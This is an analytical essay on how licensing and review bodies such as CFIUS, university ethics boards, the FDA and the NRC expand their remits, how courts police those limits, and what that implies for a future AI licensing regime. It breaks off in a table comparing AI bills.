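### How often the committee stops a deal

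Once parties file a full notice, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has 45 days to review the deal and can take 45 more to investigate. It can clear the deal, clear it with conditions set out in a "mitigation agreement", or send it to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can formally prohibit a deal. Since 2018, parties have been able to file a short declaration instead, which the committee assesses in 30 days.

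CFIUS published these figures in August 2026.

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Investigations | Notices withdrawn | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | none | 79 | 27 | 1 |
| 2017 | 237 | none | 172 | 74 | 1 |
| 2019 | 231 | 94 | 113 | 30 | 1 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 163 | 88 | 0 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 114 | 61 | 2 |

The number of filings of both kinds doubled between 2016 and 2025, and the committee now examines them much more closely. Writing in 2009, the law professor David Zaring counted only 37 in-depth investigations out of more than 1,800 filings, or about 2%. From 2016 to 2025, the committee investigated 56% of notices. Part of the increase comes from a change in the law, which now requires an investigation of deals involving foreign governments or critical infrastructure unless officials find them harmless.

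Between 2016 and 2017, the share of notices investigated rose from 46% to 73% and the share withdrawn from 16% to 31%, with no new law. A new administration had taken office, but the mix of buyers may also have changed. The share investigated fell below half in 2019, probably because the 2018 law had lengthened the first review from 30 days to 45, so officials could finish more cases without opening an investigation.

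Presidents issued orders refusing two of 207 notices in 2025, a formal refusal rate of about 1%. Companies withdrew 61 notices and filed 51 of them again, mostly to gain time to consider the committee's terms. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because the committee saw no way to remove the risk or the companies rejected its conditions. Since 37 of the refilings came in the same year, the 207 notices represent roughly 170 deals. Counting the seven informal refusals, presidents or the committee stopped nine of these deals, or about 5%. Another 15 went through with a mitigation agreement.

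*CFIUS at 50* (2026), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, uses the same figures and finds that filings have levelled off while bad outcomes have increased. That is true if one starts in 2024. The share of notices withdrawn after an investigation began rose from 23% that year to 28% in 2025, but it had been 30% in 2022. There were four presidential decisions on deals filed in 2024 and 2025, after none for the three years before. That is a clearer change, although four is a small number.

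Mondaq's *CFIUS Trends, Tactics and Transformations From the 2024 Annual Report* notes that President Biden issued orders on two deals filed in 2024. One was the first presidential action on a real-estate transaction. The other, in January 2025, blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. The steelworkers' union and both parties' 2024 presidential candidates had opposed the sale. President Trump ordered a new review, and in June 2025 he allowed the purchase with a security agreement and a "golden share" that let the government veto some of the company's decisions. The buyer came from an allied country, and the steel mills were the same in both reviews. The two presidents might honestly have differed about whether conditions could remove the risk, but a company planning a purchase would reasonably conclude that politics mattered.

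### Ethics boards: from medical experiments to interviews

American universities and hospitals that do federally funded research on people must first get approval from an ethics committee, known in law as an institutional review board (IRB). Congress required these boards for "biomedical or behavioral" research in 1974, mainly in response to medical scandals. The most important was the Tuskegee study, made public in 1972, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

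So Congress made at least some social science subject to review, but in 1981 federal officials exempted most surveys and interviews, unless the answers could be traced to a person and could harm them. Over the next ten years or so, a group of federal agencies adopted a shared version of these regulations, known as the Common Rule.

Boards nevertheless reviewed more and more low-risk work, including oral history, journalism and students' class projects. A panel at the University of Illinois criticised this in a 2005 white paper subtitled *Counteracting IRB "Mission Creep"*. According to the American Historical Association's (2006) summary, the panel argued that boards spent their effort on low-risk research and often rejected proposals unnecessarily, which threatened academic freedom and drew resources away from risky studies.

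One cause was fear of sanctions. The federal government can suspend an institution's research on human subjects, and around 2000 it did so at several leading medical centres, including Duke in 1999 and Johns Hopkins in 2001, where a healthy volunteer had died. An administrator who sends a harmless survey to the board delays the researcher by a few weeks, but for all the administrator knows, wrongly letting one skip review could put the whole institution's grants at risk. Many universities also promised the government that they would apply the rule to all their research, whoever funded it.

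Boards and their staff also decided which studies were exempt. The regulations listed the exemptions without saying who should apply them, and in 1995 the federal office in charge advised that researchers shouldn't decide for themselves. A sociologist with an exempt questionnaire therefore still had to submit it for a decision. Developers could likewise have to submit even exempt updates to a licensed AI model if the licensing body decided which ones were exempt.

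The definition of research also caused trouble, because the rule covers systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, and almost any organised set of questions can look like that. *Mission Creep*, an article in a trade newsletter for board staff, gives the example of a parks department that asked visitors what they ate and how they spent their money. The survey wasn't research in the legal sense because the department only wanted to improve the park, but people mistook such projects for research.

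The boards' remit could grow without anyone wanting more power. In Niskanen's model, an agency expands because each new case brings it money, but most board members are academics who just got extra work. Reviewers' standards may also have drifted, as they did in the experiment with research proposals, but fear of sanctions would be enough to explain the growth.

### What the boards cost and what they prevent

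The best evidence on the burden of review comes from researchers who needed many boards to approve the same study. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) sent one low-risk study of medical care to the boards of 43 clinics for military veterans. One board exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The boards' disagreement is a more serious problem than the hours, because all 43 were applying the same federal rule.

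There is little evidence on how well institutional review boards protect research participants. Illinois News Bureau quoted C. K. Gunsalus, who chaired the committee that produced the white paper, as saying that there was "almost no empirical information" about the boards, not even how many existed. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office put the number at about 2,300 and was still recommending that officials work out how to measure whether boards protect people. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady's 2011 review of 43 studies found plenty of evidence on how much boards differ, but very little on whether they make participants safer.

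The critics have no better numbers than the defenders, and the white paper's charge of frequent unnecessary rejections rests on examples and experience.

The complaints did some good. *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*, written about five years after the Illinois panel met, reports improvement since then, but Esther Thorson of the Missouri School of Journalism said journalism teachers elsewhere were still fighting their boards over what needed review.

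### Two attempts to shrink a remit

Federal agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, and most institutions had to follow the new version from January 2019. The revision excluded oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship from the rule's definition of research. It widened the exemptions for surveys and interviews and added one for harmless behavioural experiments on adults, such as having them play an online game. It also ended compulsory yearly reviews for most minimal-risk studies.

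The agencies' 2015 proposal included an online tool that would have moved the decision away from the boards. A researcher would have answered questions about a study, and if the tool returned "exempt", the institution could have relied on the answer. The final rule left the tool out, and the government continued to advise that researchers shouldn't judge their own exemptions. Many universities still make them submit a form, though a staff member usually decides instead of a full board. The exclusion of oral history has probably worked best, since anyone can recognise an oral history without a ruling. In 2003, before the exclusion, federal officials agreed with historians that most oral history fell outside the rule, but then qualified the statement so heavily that many universities carried on as before. There seems to be no national count of how much less boards review since 2019.

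The other reduction came from Congress. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's power to demand approval. Four were fairly simple: programs for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and storing or displaying test results. For these four, Congress was mostly making permanent a policy the FDA had announced in 2015 and 2016, of not enforcing its rules against many such products. This is partly why practice matched the law almost at once.

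The fifth kind was software that advises doctors. The law excludes it only if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse medical images and lets the doctor independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA didn't settle what that meant until September 2022, when it decided that software was still a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, calculated the risk of a particular disease, or advised on decisions too urgent for the doctor to check its advice. Those tests are not in the statute, and a group of software makers petitioned the FDA to withdraw them, arguing that it was reclaiming authority that Congress had removed. The FDA had a reasonable answer, since a doctor in an emergency has little time to review the basis for advice.

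In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position, saying among other things that it would not enforce its rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one makes medical sense. The boundary of what the FDA regulates moved twice in four years while the statute stayed the same.

The Act did not reduce the FDA's work on AI either. Congress kept image analysis within the definition of a medical device, and by the end of 2024 the agency had authorised about 1,000 AI-enabled devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. General-purpose chatbots have since made it less clear which software counts as a device. Gary Weissman and colleagues reported in 2025 that two large language models readily gave medical advice of the kind the FDA regards as a device's output, though the agency had authorised neither model.

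Both reforms worked where the text named something easy to recognise, such as a journalist's interview or a billing program, but when applying the text required judgement, the decision stayed with the body whose remit was being reduced.

### Does growth follow new risks?

These histories can show how a remit grows, but not how often it does, because people write about ethics boards and CFIUS on account of their growth and rarely write about bodies whose remits stayed the same. Estimating the frequency would require choosing approval bodies without regard to what became of them, then tracing each one's powers over the same number of years.

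Defenders of the growing remit of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) usually argue that it had to respond to new risks. In 1975 no foreign company could buy the location and private messages of millions of Americans, and on this view the committee would be failing at its job if it ignored such data today. Eichensehr and Hwang decline to call the expansion good or bad, because people disagree about what national security requires, the committee keeps its reasons secret, and many of the rules were new when they wrote.

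Screening also grew in other countries at the same time, which is some evidence that it didn't grow in the United States only because American officials wanted more power. Eighteen members of the European Union had screening systems by June 2021. Britain, which had intervened in deals on security grounds only 12 times since 2002, brought in a law under which it expected at least 1,000 notifications a year and about ten cases needing remedies. This looks like a response to a shared worry, mainly about China. However, the United States had been urging its allies to set up such systems, and the 2018 law allows easier treatment for investors from countries that do, so these are not independent cases.

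The defence is weaker for the ethics boards, because interviewing people did not become more dangerous between 1981 and 2005. Riskier activities stayed outside the boards' remit. According to the Illinois News Bureau, Gunsalus pointed out in 2004 that nobody regulated doctors who experimented with new surgical devices, or companies that put their employees through severe "team building".

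## Court rulings on who sets the limits of a licensing power

A company that thinks a licensing body has overstepped its mandate can ask a court to interpret the statute. Between 1984 and 2024, American judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was reasonable. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves, so a new licensing body for AI would have less freedom to interpret its mandate than older agencies had.

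### From cigarettes to fishing boats

The older practice was named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a Supreme Court case about air pollution. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the point in dispute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations reviewed by appeals courts. Agencies won 77% of the time when judges applied this test and about 39% when judges decided the question afresh. The gap probably overstates the effect of deference, because judges had some choice of test and may have picked the lenient one when they already agreed with the agency.

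Even in those years, a court could rule that an agency had exceeded its mandate. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority to regulate cigarettes. The drug law covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and the agency had evidence that manufacturers intended nicotine to do that. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the FDA must keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so it would have to ban cigarettes if the law covered them. Yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that sales would continue, and the FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no such authority. The majority also doubted that Congress would delegate such an important decision in such an obscure way.

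In 2009 Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco, and new tobacco products now need the agency's permission. The same statute lets the FDA extend its control to other tobacco products by regulation, so extending it to e-cigarettes in 2016 was not mandate creep.

In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court directly considered whether courts should defer to an agency's interpretation of the limits of its own power. Companies need permission from the local authority to put up a mobile phone mast, and the authority must decide "within a reasonable period of time". In 2009 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) interpreted this as 90 days for adding equipment to an existing mast and 150 days for other applications. Arlington and San Antonio, two Texas cities, argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret that provision and that courts should not defer to an agency about its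 own jurisdiction.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, saw no workable line between questions about an agency's jurisdiction and other questions about what its statute allows. He reasoned that an agency that gets either kind wrong has gone beyond what Congress authorised, so courts should defer on both. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, thought a court should decide for itself whether Congress had given the agency power over a question before accepting the agency's answer. So for the next eleven years, an American licensing body could settle unclear limits on its own remit, as long as its reading was reasonable and the stakes weren't too high.

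In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed "clear congressional authorization" for a plan that could restructure the energy market. Lawyers call this requirement the major questions doctrine. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that this system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. Coal plants would have had to produce less or subsidise cleaner sources (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The Court held that the Act's phrase did not clearly authorise this. Justice Elena Kagan objected that Congress had chosen broad words on purpose, so that the agency could respond to problems nobody had foreseen.

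The major questions doctrine has no fixed measure of what counts as major. It also restrains only an agency that claims a large new power, not one that quietly stops using an old one.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a law that let the government require herring boats to carry observers but did not say who should pay for them. The fisheries agency decided that the boats' owners should, at up to about $710 a day. The Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still look to the agency's view for guidance. Mark and Scher list factors that make that view persuasive, including thorough consideration, sound reasoning and consistency over time.

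Courts give the most weight to an agency's reading of its statute when the agency adopted that reading soon after the statute passed and has never changed it. A new AI licensing body therefore has a reason to claim every power it might want in its first year or two.

The ruling makes a large exception for statutes that tell the agency to define a term, or that use a word such as "appropriate" that plainly leaves room for choice. In those cases the court only checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned sensibly. Congress could still let an AI licensing body set much of its own remit by requiring licences for "models that the agency determines to be dangerous". Congress would have to supply some principle to guide the choice, but 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one.

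### Laboratory tests

One of the first large disputes after *Loper Bright* concerned laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, such as some genetic tests for cancer risk. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, traces how the FDA has treated these tests since Congress gave it its present powers over medical devices in 1976. According to the court, the agency claimed no authority over them until 1992, when it suggested in a draft that it might have some. The laboratories objected and the FDA never finalised the draft. It tried again in 2014, and two years later a House committee told it to stop and work with Congress on a new law. Congress considered several bills but passed none, and in May 2024 the FDA issued a rule anyway.

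The rule added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the FDA's definition of a diagnostic product. The agency estimated that the change would affect about 79,000 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $13 billion and $79 billion over twenty years.

Two professional associations and several others sued. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal court in Texas, struck down the rule nationwide. The statute defines a device through a list of physical things, such as instruments, machines and implants, and he held that a laboratory test is a service. A radiologist who reads an X-ray, for example, uses a device but does not manufacture one. In 1988 Congress had also passed a law on the quality of laboratory testing, which would have had little purpose if the FDA already controlled the tests.

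The FDA argued that it had claimed this power since 1977 and had chosen not to use it. The judge thought this made its case less plausible. Breaking the device law can be a crime, so on the agency's reading the whole industry had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the FDA's decision not to enforce it. A licensing body for AI could create the same situation by claiming power over every model update and then waiving the licensing requirement for most of them. Developers would have little reason to sue while the waiver lasted, and the body could withdraw it at any time.

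The judge who overturned the FDA's laboratory developed test rule cited *Loper Bright*, but he found the words of the statute plain, and under *Chevron* an agency also lost when the plain words were against it. He mentioned the major questions doctrine with approval but didn't need it. Some lawyers still presented the case as a result of the end of deference, as in Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025). The end of deference did take away the FDA's fallback argument that an unclear statute permits any reasonable reading. The government, by then under a new president, did not appeal, and the FDA rescinded the rule in September 2025, so no higher court has considered the question.

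### Small reactors

The companies that sued the NRC were challenging a 1956 rule. According to World Nuclear News' *Lawsuit challenges NRC on SMR regulation*, it requires federal licences to build and operate every American reactor, whatever its size or risk. The rule rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires a licence for a "utilization facility". The Act defines this as equipment that the commission determines, by rule, can use nuclear material in amounts that matter to national defence or in a way that affects public health and safety.

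On 30 December 2024 Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a reactor start-up, asked a federal court in Tyler, Texas, to hold the rule unlawful. They also sought exemptions for Last Energy's reactors and certain university research reactors, according to King & Spalding's *Texas, Utah and Small Modular Reactor (SMR) Developer Launch Lawsuit*. In the *Texas v. NRC First Amended Complaint* (2025), the plaintiffs said that Last Energy's reactor sits in a sealed container with steel walls twelve inches thick and has no credible way of releasing radiation. By then Florida, Louisiana, Arizona's legislature and two more reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, had joined the suit, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026).

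Other companies were less enthusiastic. Camacho (2025) reported in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* that states would probably take over any reactors that no longer fell under the NRC, and that many people in the industry feared a victory would harm them. One federal licence may well be easier to deal with than fifty state systems.

The NRC's position looked much stronger than the FDA's. Congress had written that the commission would determine which reactors needed a license, and *Loper Bright* still allows that sort of delegation. The government had adopted its reading two years after the Act and kept it for almost seventy years, whereas the FDA had left laboratory tests unregulated for most of their history. The plaintiffs' best reply was that the power to determine which reactors need a license does not let the commission declare that all of them do without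 considering the question.

No judge ruled on these arguments. ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC's SMR licensing paused until September* (2025) reports that both sides asked for a pause in 2025 to seek an agreement. According to Freedom Bunker, the original states have since filed to drop out, and on 20 October 2026 Last Energy filed the first part of an application for a construction permit, the kind of permission it had sued to avoid.

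The three companies settled with the NRC on 1 December 2026. *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of Deep Fission's filing to the securities regulator, gives the terms. The court dismissed the case permanently, and the NRC did not admit that the claims had merit. The companies gave up their claims about how the NRC had interpreted "utilization facility" in certain past proceedings, but they can still challenge a reactor rule the agency is now writing. A day later, the NRC sent Deep Fission a letter promising to work in good faith on a route to a licence. The promise is not legally enforceable and does not guarantee a licence.

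Last Energy and Florida's attorney general also petitioned the NRC itself for an order declaring that the licensing requirements don't apply to the company's reactors, according to the State AG Report's *FL AG Energized About Reducing Regulatory Burdens On Nuclear Reactors*. Under that procedure, the NRC rules on the limits of its own authority, at least until someone appeals.

An outsider may be unable to get a court to decide whether a regulator has exceeded its powers. Texas argued that the NRC had no power to license a private store for spent nuclear fuel. American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against Texas by six votes to three without deciding whether the NRC had that power. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Tosses Texas Nuclear Storage Suit per High Court* (2025) explains that Texas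 and a local landowner could not challenge the licence because they had not been parties to the licensing decision. The NRC itself decides, subject to appeal, whom to admit as a party. If an AI law had the same provision, a rival or campaign group that thought the licensing body had exceeded its remit would have to persuade that body to admit it as a party before it could challenge the approval in court.

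### A British body that won

In Britain, clinics need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to create or use a human embryo outside the body. The parents of Zain Hashmi, a young boy with a serious inherited blood disorder, hoped to have a baby whose umbilical cord blood could treat him. Doctors would test their embryos for the disorder and for a tissue match with Zain. In December 2001 the authority decided that it could license the tissue matching. Josephine Quintavalle, who ran a campaign group on reproductive ethics, went to court to argue that it couldn't.

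The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 let the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority license tests of whether embryos were "suitable" for placing in a woman. In *Quintavalle v. Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2005), Quintavalle's lawyers argued that the word referred only to the embryo's health, not to whether the child could be a tissue donor for a sick brother. She won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously sided with the authority. Lord Hoffmann held that the meaning of "suitable" depends on context, just as a suitable hat for Royal Ascot differs from a suitable hat for a cattle market.

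One worry was that this reading would let the authority allow parents to choose a child for purely social reasons. Lord Brown replied that Parliament would surely act at once if the authority ever proposed to do so. His view of legislatures is more hopeful than the one in the delegation models, where a body can keep a reading that most of Congress dislikes if one chamber prefers it.

The judges interpreted the Act themselves, without deferring to the authority, and concluded that Parliament had chosen a loose word to leave such decisions to the licensing body. An American judge could reach the same result today if the statute clearly delegated the choice.

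Another difference from the American cases is that the Hashmis needed a broad reading of the authority's mandate. Using an embryo without a licence was a crime, so tissue matching would have been illegal if the authority had no power to license it. The laboratories and reactor companies wanted a narrow reading because American law would have left them free to act outside the regulator's remit, or at least free of that regulator. An AI developer's view of a vague mandate would likewise depend on whether the law permits or prohibits what the body cannot license.

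Two years earlier, the same court had extended the 1990 Act to a technology that Parliament had not foreseen. The Act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", so an anti-abortion group argued that it did not cover cloned embryos, which are produced without fertilisation. The judges held that Parliament had meant to regulate living human embryos however they were made. In 2008 Parliament rewrote the rules and listed the purposes for which clinics may test embryos, including to find a match for a seriously ill sibling.

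A similar problem could arise if an AI statute defined models by how developers train them and developers then adopted a new method. American judges now tend to stay closer to a statute's words, and might exclude the new models from the statute until Congress acted.

### Licences for speech

If a licence covers speech, an American court also asks whether the First Amendment allows the legislature to require it. In the early 1960s Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway.

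In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because it objected to Maryland's procedure for licensing films, though it did not forbid licensing itself. A cinema owner who was refused a licence had to go to court and persuade a judge to reverse the refusal, and might wait months for a ruling while the film could not be shown. The Court required three safeguards. The censor must prove that the film lacks constitutional protection. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court. The court must then decide promptly. Justice William Brennan reasoned that because a censor's job is to censor, a censor is likely to care less about free expression than a judge would.

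Later cases relaxed these requirements. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about licences for sex shops and similar businesses, three justices thought the city needn't start the court case, because a business that depends on its licence will sue on its own. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for large events in parks, the Court held that the full safeguards don't apply if the permit decision has nothing to do with what the applicant wants to say.

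Officials also need definite criteria. In 1963 Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister, led a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without the required city permit. The city could refuse a permit whenever it thought "decency, good order, morals or convenience" called for refusal. The Supreme Court reversed Shuttlesworth's conviction in 1969 and held that a licence for expression needs narrow, objective and definite standards. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court let a newspaper challenge a mayor's broad discretion over news rack permits without first applying for one. Without definite criteria, a court can hardly tell whether an official refused a permit because of the applicant's views, and newspapers may soften their coverage to stay on good terms with him.

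That reasoning closely fits politicised vetting. An AI developer that needed a licence from officials with unlimited discretion might change its models' political answers, or its executives' public remarks, before any refusal. The rule against standardless licensing would protect the developer only if the licence covered speech.

### Code, weights and outputs

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a language model's output is speech, according to Mark and Scher. Lower courts have considered whether code is speech since the 1990s, when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court ruled that source code, the version that programmers read and write, is speech. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1999 but did not extend it to object code, which only machines read. The appeals court's decision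 never became binding precedent. Later courts have mostly accepted that source code is expressive but let governments regulate what it does. In 2001, an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs.

Engineers write, read and discuss the code that trains and runs a model, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as speech, especially in universities. Weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, are harder to classify. Mark and Scher think they resemble object code, since nobody discusses them number by number. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise describes them as mainly instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a ban on sharing dangerous weights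 would concern the capabilities they provide, not any message they express.

Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. The fact that people can't read weights doesn't settle the matter, since people can't read a music file either, and a government that licensed music files would be licensing music. But a music file contains a particular song that somebody wrote, while weights can produce millions of texts that nobody has composed. The disagreement is over whether something that produces speech is more like a recording or a printing press, and even a press has some protection.

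Model outputs raise the question of who is speaking. Salib argues that speech is protected only if it communicates something from a protected speaker, and that a model is not one. Regulating outputs would then be like regulating loudspeakers, which the First Amendment still limits, but less strictly. Mark and Scher treat a model as a tool, so what a person writes with it is that person's speech, even if the model garbles the message. Listeners also have First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court stopped the Post Office from holding back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it, although the foreign authors may have had no rights of their own. Courts have barely begun to deal with chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's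 output was speech.

### What this means for an AI licence

If weights and outputs are not speech, an AI licence raises no more First Amendment difficulty than a licence for a reactor. If they are speech, the level of scrutiny depends largely on what the licensing body tests for. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that ignores content, and the rule must substantially serve an important government interest. A rule that turns on content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to restrict little more than that interest requires.

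A court would probably apply the more lenient standard to a limit on a model's ability to break into computers. It is less clear which standard would apply to a test of whether the model explains how to make a biological weapon, because that test concerns the content of the text. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to groups on the government's terrorist list, without proof that an attack was near. But a court also asks whether a rule restricts too little to achieve its purpose. A licensing body would have trouble defending a refusal if anyone could download a foreign model that gave the same instructions.

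Another objection is that training a model to be safer can change its other answers, including political ones, so a test that looks neutral might in practice determine which opinions a model expresses. Mark and Scher reply that the aim is to prevent dangerous conduct, and that developers could probably reduce these side effects as they understand their models better. Their reply is weaker if officials can see which way the political answers shift and keep asking for more safety training.

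Courts require a much stronger justification for an outright ban on publication than for a licence. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War, and two justices wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The government has met something like that standard once, in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information. A licensing body that refused to let a developer release open weights would face the same problem if somebody leaked them.

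Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. He thinks a licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher give lawmakers similar advice. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the institute that supervised their paper as a mentored project describes it as a starting point for later work, but the paper's advice on this point is cautious and easy to defend.

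Following *Freedman* would mean departing from the FDA model in at least one important way. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and effective, whereas under *Freedman* the government has to prove its case for refusing. That is difficult when the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A law could partly address this by leaving the burden of proof with the government, as Anthropic's draft bill does, but requiring the developer to hand over its test results. A model with a dangerous capability that nobody had demonstrated would still be approved, even if the reviewers had good reason to suspect it.

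A short deadline has drawbacks too. A body under a *Freedman* deadline might rush decisions as the deadline neared, as the FDA did before its target dates, or it might protect itself by routinely going to court on the last day. It would probably need more reviewers than a body with more time.

### Companies that comply instead of suing

The disputes that reached a final ruling took years.

| Power the body claimed | Year of the claim | Year of the final ruling | Result |
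|---|---|---|---|
| FDA over cigarettes | 1996 | 2000 | Body lost |
| HFEA over tissue matching | 2001 | 2005 | Body won |
| FCC to set deadlines for phone masts | 2009 | 2013 | Body won |
| EPA to shift electricity generation | 2015 | 2022 | Body lost |
| FDA over laboratory tests | 2024 rule, after a 1992 draft | 2025 | Body lost |
| NRC over every reactor | 1956 | None (settled in 2026) | Rule stayed in place |

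This list can't be used to estimate how often agencies win, because lawyers remember these cases for changing the law, and most uses of a licensing power never lead to a case. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes that go to trial are mainly the close ones, because parties settle when both can see who would win. If they are right, the share of cases that agencies win is weak evidence of how often agencies overreach.

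If a case takes four years, a developer that sued over a refused licence might win the right to release a model that nobody wants any more. The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted less time than most appeals take to get a hearing. Judges can act faster by temporarily suspending a decision, but they hesitate to do that when the government warns of a danger to national security.

No court tested the doubtful legal authority behind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Critics thought Biden had stretched the law, and Mark and Scher doubt that it could support a licensing scheme. Nobody had challenged the order by the time President Trump revoked it in 2025. Companies had little reason to sue, since the order mostly required them to report information, and avoiding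 that paperwork would not have been worth the lost goodwill.

A licensing body's choice of procedure also affects whether courts review how it reads its powers. An American agency that changes its remit through a formal rule usually has to publish a draft, take comments, reply to them and send the result to the White House. Mark and Scher estimate that White House review takes up to 90 days before a comment period of 30 to 60 days and up to 90 days after it, so a major rule could take seven or eight months on top of the time for drafting and replies. Guidance, which sets out how the agency reads the law without formally binding anyone, is much quicker, and courts often decline to review it until the agency applies it to a particular company. The FDA used guidance in 2022 for its narrow reading of the exemption for medical software. A company that changes its product to fit the guidance never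 gives a judge the chance to decide whether the guidance was right.

The laboratories could sue largely through their associations, which spread the cost and meant that few had to sue their own regulator in their own names. A frontier developer refused a license would have few allies to share a lawsuit with. Its rivals might even welcome the refusal, and it would probably need the same officials to decide on its next model a few months later.

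## How AI laws, bills and proposals define scope and who may change it

American judges now interpret licensing statutes for themselves, so the words lawmakers choose matter more than they did under *Chevron*. Since 2024, lawmakers and advocates have drafted many AI laws, bills and proposals, which differ widely on who may widen a licensing body's remit.

### Seven texts

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have barred companies from releasing a very large model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had published a draft bill for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act,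 which would have set up a licensing agency in the strict sense.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill had not moved beyond a Senate committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's page on the bill (2025). One title of a longer draft from Sen. Blackburn's office has the same section headings.

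Two more bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the broader draft Great American AI Act. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The first was still pending in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), as was the second in late August (PolicyRisk, *AI Kill Switch Act*).

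The table compares these five with the scheme in *Certified Safe* and with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the only one of the seven in force. The row for the AI Act covers its rules on the most capable models.

| Text | What it covers | Who may change that | Can the body block a release? | Criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, at a cost above $100 million | A state agency, with a board's approval, for the operations only | Not itself; the attorney general can sue | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The case is in court from the start |
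| Responsible Advanced AI Act | Upper tiers of a four-tier scale | The agency | Yes, by refusing a permit | Precautions against major security risks | Federal courts |
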